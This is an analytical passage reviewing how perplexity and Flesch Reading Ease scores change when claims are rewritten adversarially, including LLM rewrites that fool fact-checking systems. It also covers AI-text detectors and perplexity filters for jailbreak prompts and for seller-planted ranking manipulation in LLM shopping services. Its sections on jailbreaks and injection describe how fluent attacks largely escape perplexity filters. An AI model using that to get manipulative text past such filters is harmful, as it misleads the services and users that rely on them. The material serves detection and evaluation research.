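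*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a similar pattern. In one example, the perplexity of a short Chinese sentence fell from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words preceded it. Across several datasets, average perplexity also fell as average text length rose.

Wang and colleagues then damaged their texts on purpose by repeating the last few tokens. The last column gives the share of texts whose perplexity rose, as one would want it to:

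| Tokens repeated | Number of repeats | Mean perplexity | Texts that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 412 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 88 | 25% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating the last ten tokens once cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36. Once a phrase starts to repeat, the rest of it is easy to predict, and each predictable token lowers the mean loss. The drop is greatest for short texts with high scores. If a five-token heading has a perplexity of 10,000 and its repetition is perfectly predictable, the score falls to 100. Adding ten perfectly predictable tokens to a 90-token text with a perplexity of 50 lowers the score only to 34.

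In the row for a single repeated token, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, but the mean fell by 43%, presumably because the few texts with enormous scores fell so far. Reporting only the mean would give the wrong typical direction of change.

In a third experiment, removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. A full stop at the end of a complete sentence is often easy to predict, so deleting it removes a small loss from the average. If a text has a perplexity of 100 and its full stop has a probability of 0.5, deleting the full stop raises the score to 154 for a text of 10 tokens, but only to 104 for a text of 100. This fits the finding that short texts changed most.

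The details of this experiment are less clear than those of the other two. Wang and colleagues describe its texts as unfiltered, whereas the set that averaged 412 excluded texts of fewer than three words. Excluding very short texts should raise the average length and lower the mean perplexity, yet the unfiltered texts are longer on average, at 102 tokens compared with 87, and have a lower mean perplexity. The study also gives a "normal ratio" of 12.51% for the missing final mark without defining "normal", so it is unclear how many texts' scores rose. The direction of the effect makes sense, but its exact size shouldn't be applied to other collections.

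### Later tests and a defence

Larger models have the same problem with repetition. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, altered the internal workings of language models to make them mention topics such as yoga, which often produced repetitive text. They measured its perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than GPT-2, and found that the scores did not match ratings of the text's coherence. They suggest that highly repetitive text can have low perplexity even when it is poor.

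*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of whether perplexity tracks fluency. It compared perplexity, measured with the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2-13B, with fluency ratings from another LLM, which agreed reasonably well with human ratings (kappa 0.62). Across 48 combinations of a model and a method for steering its output, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Repetitive text such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" had low perplexity, and some fluent but unusual sentences had high perplexity. The *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

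That result depends on a collection with a lot of repetition, which the type-token ratio detects well. The ratio would help little with one-sentence claims. For example, "Critics say the film is bad" and its full rewrite contain no repeated words, so both have a ratio of 1. Macocco and colleagues also acknowledge that perplexity may be better for comparing models than for judging individual texts, although the zero correlation they found comes from averages.

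*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence in favour of perplexity. The researchers studied eight programs that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones and vice versa. People rated from 0 to 100 whether a native speaker could have written each result. To measure perplexity, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-2 further on formal sentences and another on informal ones, then used the copy that matched the intended style.

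For rewrites into formal English, programs with lower average perplexity received better average ratings, with an absolute correlation of 0.96. When single sentences were compared, people preferred the one with lower perplexity about 76% of the time. For rewrites into informal English, the correlation was weaker, at 0.65, and people preferred the sentence with lower perplexity in about 68% of comparisons. Lai and colleagues conclude that perplexity is usable for formal rewrites and clearly less reliable for informal ones.

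The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks because the programs fall into two widely separated groups. Five had perplexities between 26 and 57 on the formal sentences, and the other three were between 152 and 218. A gap that large can produce a very high correlation even if perplexity ranks programs poorly within each group. Among the sentences from any single program, the correlation was only 0.30 to 0.62. Still, all eight programs rewrote the same sentences, which probably kept differences in length small, and few of the results are likely to have been as repetitive as the carrot example. Perplexity does seem to carry information about fluency under those conditions. The fact-checking study used a GPT-2 without this extra training, on texts of clearly different lengths.

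Researchers have proposed several corrections to the score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides the square of a diversity measure, based on the share of different two-word sequences, by the logarithm of perplexity. This penalises repetition. In a single sentence, however, nearly every two-word sequence is different, so the diversity measure is close to 1 and the formula still ranks texts by perplexity.

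Researchers who study how natural sentences sound to people have used another correction, SLOR, which Pauls and Klein first introduced for a different task in 2012. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) gives it as

SLOR = [ln P(S) − ln U(S)] / |S|

Here P(S) is the probability of the sentence according to the language model, U(S) is its probability based on word frequencies alone, and |S| is its length. SLOR is meant to filter out the effects of sentence length and rare words. Perplexity already adjusts for length in the same way, because its logarithm is -ln P(S) divided by |S|. SLOR adds an allowance for rare words, which would help with claims full of unusual names. It wouldn't remove the advantage that later words get from having more context.

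### The perplexity column

The originals in the fact-checking study had an average perplexity of about 207, compared with 73 to 111 for the rewrites. Bethany and Chiang call the drop unsurprising, because an LLM wrote the rewrites and tends to produce word sequences to which other language models also assign high probability. That may well be part of the reason, but the rewrites are also 28% to 54% longer, which could lower perplexity too.

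The originals average 103 characters, or roughly 20 to 26 tokens at 4 or 5 characters per token. That is in the range where Wang and colleagues found the highest and least stable scores. The rewrites are still short, at 26 to 40 tokens, but their greater length alone should lower their perplexity.

The last column of the table below shows that the drop requires little beyond added text. It gives the perplexity that the added tokens would need to produce the published average if a rewrite kept every original token at its old probability and only added new ones. This assumes that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of characters.

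| System fooled | Rewrite length | Perplexity | Change from originals | Perplexity needed in the added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 159.46 | 73.06 | −65% | 11 |
| Verifact | 154.68 | 101.34 | −51% | 24 |
| ClaimBuster | 132.34 | 110.56 | −47% | 12 |
| Perplexity (the service) | 148.34 | 88.84 | −57% | 13 |

These values are low for short texts, but many of the words that lengthen a sentence are easy to predict, such as "that" after "have reportedly suggested". The calculation treats each average as a single text and leaves out the word replacements that real rewrites also make. It therefore can't show that length caused the drop, only that the drop could occur without any of the original wording becoming more predictable.

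The differences between the four systems also loosely fit a length effect. The rewrites that fooled ICL are the longest and have the lowest perplexity, while those that fooled ClaimBuster are the shortest and have the highest. For the other two systems, the longer rewrites have the higher perplexity, which is the reverse of the expected order.

Some features of the originals may have raised their average too. The capitals in headlines, such as the one about smallpox vaccines, are less common in running text and can split words into more tokens. Headlines also usually lack a final full stop, so a rewrite that adds one would gain a predictable token. If the study averaged the individual perplexities, a few claims with very high scores could raise the result substantially, since one claim with a perplexity of 10,000 would add about 20 to the average of 500 claims. The description of the analysis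 specifies a pre-trained GPT-2 and the exponential of the loss, but not the model's size, how the first token was treated or how the scores were averaged.

### Separating length from authorship

The easiest test uses the existing texts. GPT-2 produces a loss for every token, so a researcher can compare the originals and rewrites at each token position, where both have the same amount of preceding text. If the rewrites still have lower losses, extra length can't be the whole explanation. If the gap mostly disappears, length probably accounts for much of it. The comparison is imperfect because the twentieth token may be near the end of an original but in the middle of its rewrite.

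Another option is to put the same neutral paragraph before every text and count only the text's own losses. This reduces the penalty on words near the beginning of the text, although later words in a longer claim still have more relevant context.

Neither test can separate the effect of an LLM's word choice from the effect of rewriting in general. Separating them would require people and an LLM to each rewrite the same claims twice, once at the original length and once about 40% longer. If the longer versions scored lower regardless of who wrote them, length would be a cause. If the LLM's versions scored lower than the human ones at both lengths, authorship would be a cause. The four average scores would show roughly how much each factor contributes.

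For any of these comparisons, the average change in log perplexity within each pair is a better summary than the difference between the two mean perplexities. On a log scale, a fall from 200 to 100 counts as much as one from 2,000 to 1,000, so a few originals with unusually high perplexity can't determine the result.

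## What high and low perplexity reveal about a rewrite

Altering a text can raise or lower its perplexity. Typos and ill-fitting synonyms usually raise it, because they replace a token with a less probable one. A full rewrite by an LLM usually lowers it, because language models tend to assign high probability to each other's wording. A text can therefore be unnatural by being either too surprising or too predictable.

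Whether a rewrite raises or lowers perplexity depends on how probable the new wording is, not on how much of the text changed. Correcting a typo is a very small edit, but it usually lowers perplexity. A full rewrite can raise perplexity if the program that produced it writes badly. SCPN's ungrammatical sentence about "incendiary genius", for example, probably has a higher perplexity than its original.

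Opposite shifts in perplexity can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the adversarial texts in a collection are word substitutions that raise perplexity from 100 to 250, and the other half are LLM rewrites that lower it from 100 to 40. The average change in log perplexity is then zero, although every text's perplexity changed by a factor of 2.5. A study that mixes kinds of alteration should report each kind separately.

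### How much small edits raise perplexity

In 2023, Ge, Hu and Zhao, in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, used GPT-2 to score 20,981 pairs of originals and adversarial texts. They ran five attack methods against three classifiers, on single sentences from SST-2 and full reviews from IMDb. The adversarial texts had the higher average perplexity in all 30 combinations. These are the averages for attacks on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018:

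| Method | Kind of alteration | SST-2 originals | SST-2 adversarial | IMDb originals | IMDb adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character change | 318 | 851 | 88.6 | 138.3 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 324 | 1,087 | 86.2 | 218.8 |
| Genetic | Word substitution | 316 | 927 | 86.9 | 162.9 |
| PWWS | Word substitution | 317 | 793 | 93.3 | 185.0 |
| SememePSO | Word substitution | 353 | 872 | 93.0 | 128.0 |

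Average perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4 on SST-2 and 1.4 to 2.5 on IMDb. Length probably explains part of the difference between the datasets, since one odd word raises the perplexity of a full review less than that of a single sentence. A few extreme texts also inflate the SST-2 averages. The PWWS texts, for example, have a mean of 793 and a standard deviation of 2,230. Because raw perplexities are far from normally distributed, Ge and colleagues ran their statistical tests on the logarithms, which also showed a large difference in every combination.

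The absolute perplexity values are harder to compare with those in other studies because Ge and colleagues describe their GPT-2 as the 1.5-billion-parameter version but link to the page for the smallest one.

### Filters for surprising text

The first perplexity filters for adversarial prompts, from 2023, targeted *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to make an LLM comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks contain a gibberish string that a program has optimised token by token. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of the strings from one such program had a perplexity above 1,000. Their filter flagged prompts above a perplexity threshold, but it also caught ordinary prompts. They therefore added a classifier that considered the number of tokens as well, presumably because high perplexity is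 less suspicious in a very short prompt.

Jain and colleagues, also in 2023, scored prompts in short windows instead of as a whole. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to protect shopping and search services in which an LLM ranks the results. Sellers write the product descriptions the LLM reads, so they can add text that raises their own product's ranking.

The perplexity part of SCI-Defense runs the smallest GPT-2 over the first 1,024 tokens of a description, splits them into separate ten-token windows, and flags the description if any window's perplexity exceeds 20,000. That threshold is very high, given that guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257. But product descriptions are full of model numbers such as "EMH151" that are almost impossible to predict, and a legitimate description may have a hundred windows,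 any of which could trigger the filter.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter mainly on fluent sales arguments written by an LLM. Its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.664, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a threshold chosen to flag about 1% of honest descriptions, it caught 2.8% of one kind of attack and 5.4% of the other.

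At those rates, the filter would be nearly useless on its own. If 100 of 10,000 descriptions contained such an attack, it would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 129 of the others, since its actual false-positive rate was 1.3%. In the full system, another LLM checks for signs of manipulative persuasion and makes almost all the detections in fluent text. The perplexity filter is kept because it can check for unnatural strings with little compute.

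Perplexity does better on machine-optimised prompts. It had an AUC of 0.92 on 1,776 of them that another team had released, but the threshold of 20,000 caught only 22% because it came from a different collection of product descriptions.

### Detectors for predictable text

AI-text detectors often look for low perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested this approach on two question-answering datasets. HC3 contains answers from people and from ChatGPT. ELI5 contains only human answers, so the researchers generated LLM answers with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They paired each human answer with an LLM answer whose word count was within 20% of its own, so length can explain little of the difference between the two groups.

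| Collection | Median perplexity, human answers | Median perplexity, LLM answers | AUC when low perplexity counts as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 0.910 |
| ELI5 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 0.907 |

These figures are for the smallest GPT-2. Baidya and colleagues reversed the perplexity scale before calculating the AUCs. Without that step, the AUC would be about 0.09 for both collections, and a filter designed to catch gibberish would flag the human answers as suspicious.

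A larger scoring model made little difference. Across five models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. The largest, with about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, did slightly worse on HC3 and slightly better on ELI5. But the LLMs that wrote the answers are now old, and newer ones may leave a weaker or stronger signal.

Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, compared two kinds of LLM. LLaMA writes from left to right, one token at a time. LLaDA is a *diffusion model*, which starts with a row of blanks, fills them all in, and then revises the words it is least sure of over several rounds. Both models rephrased 500 abstracts of research papers, and both also wrote new abstracts from the titles alone. The average GPT-2 perplexities were:

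| Writer | Rephrasing an abstract | Writing from the title |
|---|---|---|
| Human (the original abstract) | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| LLaMA | 18.4 | 25.3 |
| LLaDA | 44.6 | 17.3 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that detectors built for left-to-right models would miss text from diffusion models. Only the rephrased abstracts support this, because when LLaDA wrote new abstracts from just a title, its text was more predictable than LLaMA's. LLaDA's rephrasings also shared more wording with the originals than LLaMA's did, so their perplexity may have matched the human figure because they kept much of the human text.

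Added length may not be the only reason perplexity fell by 47% to 65% in the fact-checking rewrites. LLaMA's rephrasing lowered perplexity by 57%, even though Tarım and Onan limited its output to 128 tokens, which probably left little room for added length. An LLM's choice of words therefore seems able to cause a drop of that size. The comparison is loose because the texts differed in length and the LLMs were different. Tarım and Onan also set LLaMA to pick the most probable token every time, which makes its text more predictable than usual.

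Like the words that LLMs overuse, low perplexity is also likely in honest writing that someone has polished with an LLM.

### When perplexity gives no warning

Some adversarial texts are about as predictable as clean ones. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues of 100 jailbreak prompts, six target models and five thresholds, a perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared adversarial and clean documents from three question-answering datasets. The AUCs were 0.548 for general questions, 0.760 for multi-step reasoning questions, and 0.197 for financial questions, where the clean texts were less predictable.

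Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B, a larger model than GPT-2, so a weak scoring model is an unlikely explanation. Reversing the scale would raise the AUC for the financial questions from 0.197 to 0.803, but lower it for the multi-step questions from 0.760 to 0.240. Someone using perplexity on a new collection would need known adversarial texts from that collection to find out whether high perplexity, low perplexity or neither indicates an adversarial text.

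### Choosing a threshold

An AUC measures how well a score ranks texts, but a filter also needs a cut-off. This is usually set by scoring a sample of clean texts and deciding what share of them the filter may wrongly flag. With 1,000 clean texts and a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, a filter for surprising text would use the perplexity that only ten of them exceed, and a filter for predictable text would use the value that only ten fall below. A filter for both would have to split the ten false positives between the two ends, for example five at each, so it would catch fewer adversarial texts at either end than a filter that used all ten there.

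The cut-off is imprecise because so few texts determine it. If ten texts in a sample of 1,000 lie beyond it, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Yu and colleagues' study used an even smaller sample for the machine-optimised prompts, with 429 honest descriptions, and the threshold of 20,000 flagged one of them. Allowing a false-positive rate of 1%, or about four descriptions, would have lowered the threshold to about 8,757 and caught between 23% and 63% of the prompts, depending on the model that produced them. But Yu and colleagues found that value by looking at the test texts themselves, whereas a threshold for new texts has to be set before they arrive.

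The clean sample also has to come from the same genre as the altered texts. In the studies discussed so far, GPT-2 gave unaltered texts average perplexities of 43 for research abstracts, about 90 for full film reviews (IMDb), about 207 for political claims and more than 300 for single sentences from reviews (SST-2). The adversarial IMDb reviews averaged 119 to 219, less than the unaltered SST-2 sentences. A threshold that caught most altered reviews would therefore also flag a large share of unaltered sentences.

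An AI-text detector would have the same problem with the fact-checking rewrites. Their average perplexities of 73 to 111 are low for political claims but well above the human median of 44 in HC3. A detector calibrated on HC3 would probably classify most of them as human, even though GPT-4o wrote them all. Calibrating it on political claims should help, but how much depends on how widely the originals' perplexities vary, which the published averages don't show.

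False positives affect some writers and kinds of text more than others. A filter for surprising text is most likely to flag writing by people who misspell words, use dialect, mix languages or mention unusual names and product codes. A detector for predictable text is more likely to flag standard legal notices, form letters, famous passages that appear many times in GPT-2's training data, and writing by people who rely on a few common phrases in a second language.

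Such errors could be frequent. With the best cut-off for the smallest GPT-2, Baidya and colleagues reached an accuracy of 88% on HC3 and 84% on ELI5. If the detector was equally accurate on human and machine answers, it wrongly flagged about 12% of the human answers in HC3 and 16% in ELI5. The reported accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen each cut-off on the same texts they tested it on.

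### Comparing a text with its original

Comparing a rewrite's perplexity with the original's reduces the influence of genre. A surname that GPT-2 can't predict, for example, raises the perplexity of both versions, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

Results from Ge and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this helps. When DeepWordBug attacked BERT on IMDb, average perplexity rose from 88.6 to 138.3, with standard deviations of 40.2 and 63.9. If log perplexity is roughly normally distributed in each group, a random adversarial review would have a higher perplexity than a random original about 76% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.76.

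The rise seems to have been much more consistent within pairs. Ge and colleagues report an effect size of 1.87 on the log scale, which is the average difference divided by a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group would give only about 1.0, so they presumably used the standard deviation of the changes within pairs. If so, perplexity rose in about 97% of the pairs.

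The change in perplexity from the original is therefore the better measure for a study that has both texts. It still can't show why the text changed, and spam filters and fact-checkers can't use it because they receive only the altered version.

### Scores that replace the missing original

Several detectors of AI-written text make up for the missing original by creating something else to compare the text with. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies. As Tarım and Onan explain, its score is

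D(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x′)

where p(x) is the probability of the text according to a language model and the average covers the altered copies x′. An LLM tends to choose wording that is more probable than the alternatives nearby, so most small changes make its text less probable and D is clearly positive. A person's wording is less often the most probable option, so the same changes have a smaller effect. The method works best if the scoring model also wrote the text, which a user usually can't know.

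*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) needs only one altered copy of each text. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and then compares the perplexities before and after, for example by taking their ratio. In the paper's data, AI-written texts had similar perplexities before the shuffle and widely varying ones after it, while the spread for human texts changed less.

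This method still needs calibration for each genre. La Cava and Tagarelli first calculate the typical ranges for human and AI-written texts in a genre, then check which range fits a new text better. If neither fits, the program can leave the text unlabeled. This is useful for texts like headlines, which the program might otherwise label confidently by comparing them with full articles.

Binoculars, from 2024, compares two language models instead of two versions of the text. It divides the text's log perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. The second number estimates how hard the text would be to predict whoever wrote it. This matters most when the subject is unusual. Take these two invented texts, with the baseline written as a perplexity:

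| Text | Perplexity | Baseline | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM's paragraph about a rare disease | 60 | 100 | 0.89 |
| A person's email about lunch | 40 | 35 | 1.04 |

The email's raw perplexity of 40 is lower than the paragraph's 60, which would make the email look more like the work of an LLM. The ratio reverses the order because the paragraph is more predictable than its subject would suggest, and the email is slightly less so.

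Using a second model doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. Baidya and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the log probability of a text under a large model minus its log probability under a small one. Its AUC was 0.50 on HC3 and 0.69 on ELI5, compared with about 0.91 for ordinary perplexity on both. The subtraction probably removed much of the useful signal, because both models can easily predict LLM text. Binoculars uses a different baseline, so it wouldn't necessarily fail too.

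## Flesch Reading Ease: whether the text became harder to read

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Flesch Reading Ease estimates how hard it is for people to read, using two averages that anyone can work out by hand:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Rudolf Flesch introduced the formula in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). In a later book, *How to Write Plain English*, he called a text scoring 0 practically unreadable and one scoring 100 extremely easy, and set 60 as the minimum for plain English. His samples averaged 92 for comics, 65 for Reader's Digest, 52 for Time and 43 for the Wall Street Journal.

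Here are the scores for the running example and some other sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critics say the film is bad." | 6 | 7 | 102.0 |
| "…is b@d." | 6 | 7 | 102.0 |
| "…is not bad." | 7 | 8 | 103.0 |
| "…is adverse." | 6 | 8 | 87.9 |
| Full rewrite | 11 | 20 | 41.9 |
| "Buses to the coast are slow." | 6 | 7 | 102.0 |

The original scores above 100, which is possible because the scale goes up to 121.22, the score for a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word. The scale has no lower limit, and the one-word sentence "Disappointing" scores −133.

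The full rewrite scores 60 points below the original. Its longer words account for 55 of those points and its longer sentence for the other 5.

The formula uses nothing else about the text. The unrelated sentence about buses gets the same score as the original, and so would the ungrammatical "Bad is film the say critics". Adding "not" reverses the meaning but raises the score by a point, because "not" is a short word.

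### What one syllable can do

Each extra syllable lowers the score of an n-word text by 84.6/n points. The drop is less than 1 point for the 100-word samples that Flesch's method used, but 5 points for a 17-word claim and 14 for the six-word original. Replacing "bad" with "adverse" therefore lowers the original's score from above 100 to 88, although hardly anyone would find the sentence that much harder to read.

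The mild rewrite of "CO2 is not a pollutant" as "CO2 is generally not considered a pollutant" changes the score even more, from 49 to 6, counting "CO2" as three syllables. The change for a single short pair is therefore close to meaningless. Averages over several hundred pairs are much steadier, because the effects of individual word choices partly cancel out.

### How software counts syllables and sentences

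Syllable counts differ between programs. For the fact-checking study, Bethany, Chiang and their co-authors used Textstat, a free Python package. According to its documentation page, PyPI's *Textstat*, the package takes syllable counts for US English from CMUdict, a pronouncing dictionary. For most other languages it uses Pyphen, a hyphenation program.

The dictionary was added recently, in version 0.7.5, to make counting more accurate, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of textstat*. Version 0.7.6 was a complete rewrite prompted by rounding in the middle of calculations. Rounding the original example's 1.167 syllables per word to 1.2, for instance, would lower its score from 102 to 99. The description of the fact-checking analysis gives the package's name but not its version.

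Other tools estimate syllables using rules of thumb. A Rust package of the same name, described in Docs.rs' *textstat*, counts groups of vowels and adjusts for silent "e". Counting vowel groups alone would give "created" two syllables instead of three.

Unusual spelling can also distort the score. Textstat removes punctuation before it counts words, which should turn "b@d" into "bd". Most rules would still count that as one word of one syllable, so the score should stay at 102. A typo can change the score more if the program looks up syllable counts in a dictionary and estimates them for words it doesn't find. The dictionary gives "graced" one syllable, but a rule that counts groups of vowels would probably give the misspelling "gaced" two. If a program counts "CO2" as one syllable instead of three, the original claim scores 83 instead of 49.

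Full stops can also make a program miscount, because not all of them end a sentence. The smallpox headline from the fact-checking study, "U.S. Orders MILLIONS Of Smallpox Vaccines Amid Global Monkeypox Outbreak", scores 27.5 as one sentence of 10 words and 20 syllables. A program that strips the stops and treats "US" as the word "us" counts 19 syllables, which gives 35.9. If it also ends a sentence after "U.S.", the score reaches 41.0. A researcher can reduce such errors by using the same program version for both texts in a pair and checking the most extreme scores by hand.

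### The reading-ease column

In the fact-checking study, the originals averaged 64.40 and the successful rewrites averaged between 39.58 and 43.48. That is roughly the difference between Reader's Digest and the Wall Street Journal on Flesch's list.

The team describes the change as a decrease of about 32% to 39%. These percentages mean little because the Flesch scale has an arbitrary zero. If Flesch had started his formula at 306.835 instead of 206.835, every text would score 100 points higher. The fall would still be 20.9 to 24.8 points, but it would be a decrease of 13% to 15%.

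Longer sentences alone can't explain a fall of that size. Each sentence would need 21 to 24 more words, but the rewrites gained only 29 to 56 characters, or about 5 to 9 words. Longer words alone could explain it, because about one extra syllable for every four words would lower the score by that much.

The cause is probably a mixture of the two. The table below assumes one sentence per text and six characters per word, including the space after it.

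| System fooled | Fall in reading ease | Added words | Points due to longer sentences | Extra syllables per word needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 24.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.18 |
| Verifact | 24.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 0.19 |
| ClaimBuster | 20.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity (the service) | 21.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 0.16 |

On these assumptions, longer words account for most of the fall in reading ease in every row. Words lengthened about as much in the ClaimBuster rewrites as in the Verifact rewrites, so the ClaimBuster rewrites seem to have lost the least reading ease mainly because they are the shortest. But where a rewrite merged several sentences from the original, as with the claim about university endowments, sentence length will have mattered more than the table indicates.

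A small rewrite can produce such a fall. A claim of 17 words and 25 syllables scores 65. Adding "reportedly" lowers the score to 52, and adding "potentially" as well lowers it to 41, so two of the hedges that the rewrites favoured are enough to reproduce the whole change. "Some" and "might" are on the same list, but adding those two instead would raise the score to 67, because they have only one syllable each.

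Bethany, Chiang and their co-authors conclude that the fact-checkers do worse on claims with complex sentence structures, sophisticated vocabulary or intricate phrasing. The reading-ease scores can't support the conclusion about sentence structure, because the formula measures sentences only by their length. The scores are also weak evidence about vocabulary if a couple of long adverbs could account for the fall.

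### The simplification experiment

The same team tested its conclusion by having GPT-4o simplify the adversarial texts before the fact-checkers received them. The team instructed GPT-4o to keep the exact meaning, remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers, use simple and direct language, and keep the text natural.

| System | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Reduction |
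|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 39.91 | 52.91 | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
| Verifact | 39.58 | 53.31 | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| ClaimBuster | 43.48 | 55.67 | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |
| Perplexity (the service) | 43.28 | 54.96 | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |

After simplification, reading ease rose by 12 to 14 points, and 40% to 65% of the successful attacks stopped working. This is a good result for such a simple defence. The table covers only adversarial texts, so it doesn't show whether simplifying every incoming claim would cause new errors on honest ones.

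The experiment is much weaker evidence that the original errors happened because the texts were hard to read. GPT-4o's instructions were to remove ambiguous qualifiers, which would include words like "reportedly". Deleting that word from the 17-word example raises reading ease by 13 points, about as much as the average rise. A fact-checker may do better without the hedge because the claim is definite again, and the higher reading-ease score would then be a side effect. Simplification probably also made the texts shorter and closer in wording to the original claims, which could help a system find the right evidence.

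Another problem with the inference is that each adversarial text had fooled its system as worded, and further rewriting might stop it from doing so, even if the result were harder to read.

Across the four systems, there is no sign of a close connection between gains in reading ease and reductions in attack success. Simplification recovered between 53% and 58% of the lost reading ease for each system, but the reductions in attack success varied far more. Verifact had the largest rise in reading ease, while ICL had the largest reduction in attack success. The systems work differently, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of reading difficulty.

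A better experiment would vary hedging and difficulty separately. "Some critics seem to think that the film might be bad" is full of hedges but easy to read, with a score of 103, while "Reviewers consider the film disappointing" has no hedges and scores −1. If fact-checkers failed more often on difficult, unhedged claims than on plain originals, difficulty would be a plausible cause, whereas if they failed mainly on easy, hedged claims, hedging would be. A third group of texts, which an LLM had rephrased without changing either property, would show how many attacks stop working after any rewrite.

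### Whether the formula matches readers

A lower score is evidence of harder reading only if the formula's scores match how hard people find a text to read. Flesch himself had doubts about this. He based the formula on reading-test results, and in 1948 he wrote that children's grade levels on such tests were not the best standard. He thought data on how easily adults read would be far better, but none existed.

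Several recent studies have compared readability formulas with human judgement. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) used five collections of English texts. The table gives Kendall's tau without its sign. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column is for Llama-3.3-70B, an LLM that rated each text from 0 to 100.

| Collection | Average words | Flesch Reading Ease | LLM rating |
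|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 66 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 199 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Explanations selected by people | 99 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| School science explanations | 183 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

A tau of 0.37 means the formula puts about 68% of pairs of excerpts in the same order as people do, where guessing would get 50%. The LLM matches people's order for about 80% of pairs from the same excerpts. Counting the difficult words in a text did better than Flesch's formula in three of the five collections.

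Belem and colleagues also looked at why people rated 90 of the explanations as they did. People most often cited wording, but they also mentioned examples, analogies and the stage of schooling at which a topic is usually taught. Syllable counts can reflect these other factors only by coincidence.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found a weaker link between Flesch Reading Ease and readers' ratings of 60 science summaries. The correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for five language models. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most formulas placed it at college level or above. It explained that "acute respiratory distress syndrome" is a very serious lung disease, which helps a reader but can't offset the effect of the long words on the score.

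Adversarial pairs raise the narrower question of whether a *change* in the score matches a change in difficulty. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, tested this with 600 simplified sentences that crowdworkers had rated for simplicity. They calculated more than 1,000 measures, including Flesch Reading Ease, for each sentence before and after simplification. The best measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with the ratings. Flesch was not among the top ten, so its correlation can't have been above 0.15. For whole paragraphs, the best measure reached 0.30, and Flesch was again outside the top ten.

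In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) collected the kind of data Flesch had wanted by tracking the eyes of 638 adults reading 162 paragraphs from Guardian articles. Each paragraph had an original version and one simplified by language teachers, and about 106 people read each version. For every paragraph, the team compared the change in readability score between the two versions with the changes in how long people looked at words, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes moved back.

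The traditional formulas, including Flesch's, predicted these changes poorly. Most did better when the team compared different texts instead of two versions of the same text, which suggests that differences in topic explain part of their apparent success. The scores came from Textstat 0.7.4, the last version before it began using a pronouncing dictionary to count syllables, so better counts might improve the result for Flesch somewhat. LLMs also predicted the changes poorly, although they had matched people's ratings better than the formulas did in the other studies.

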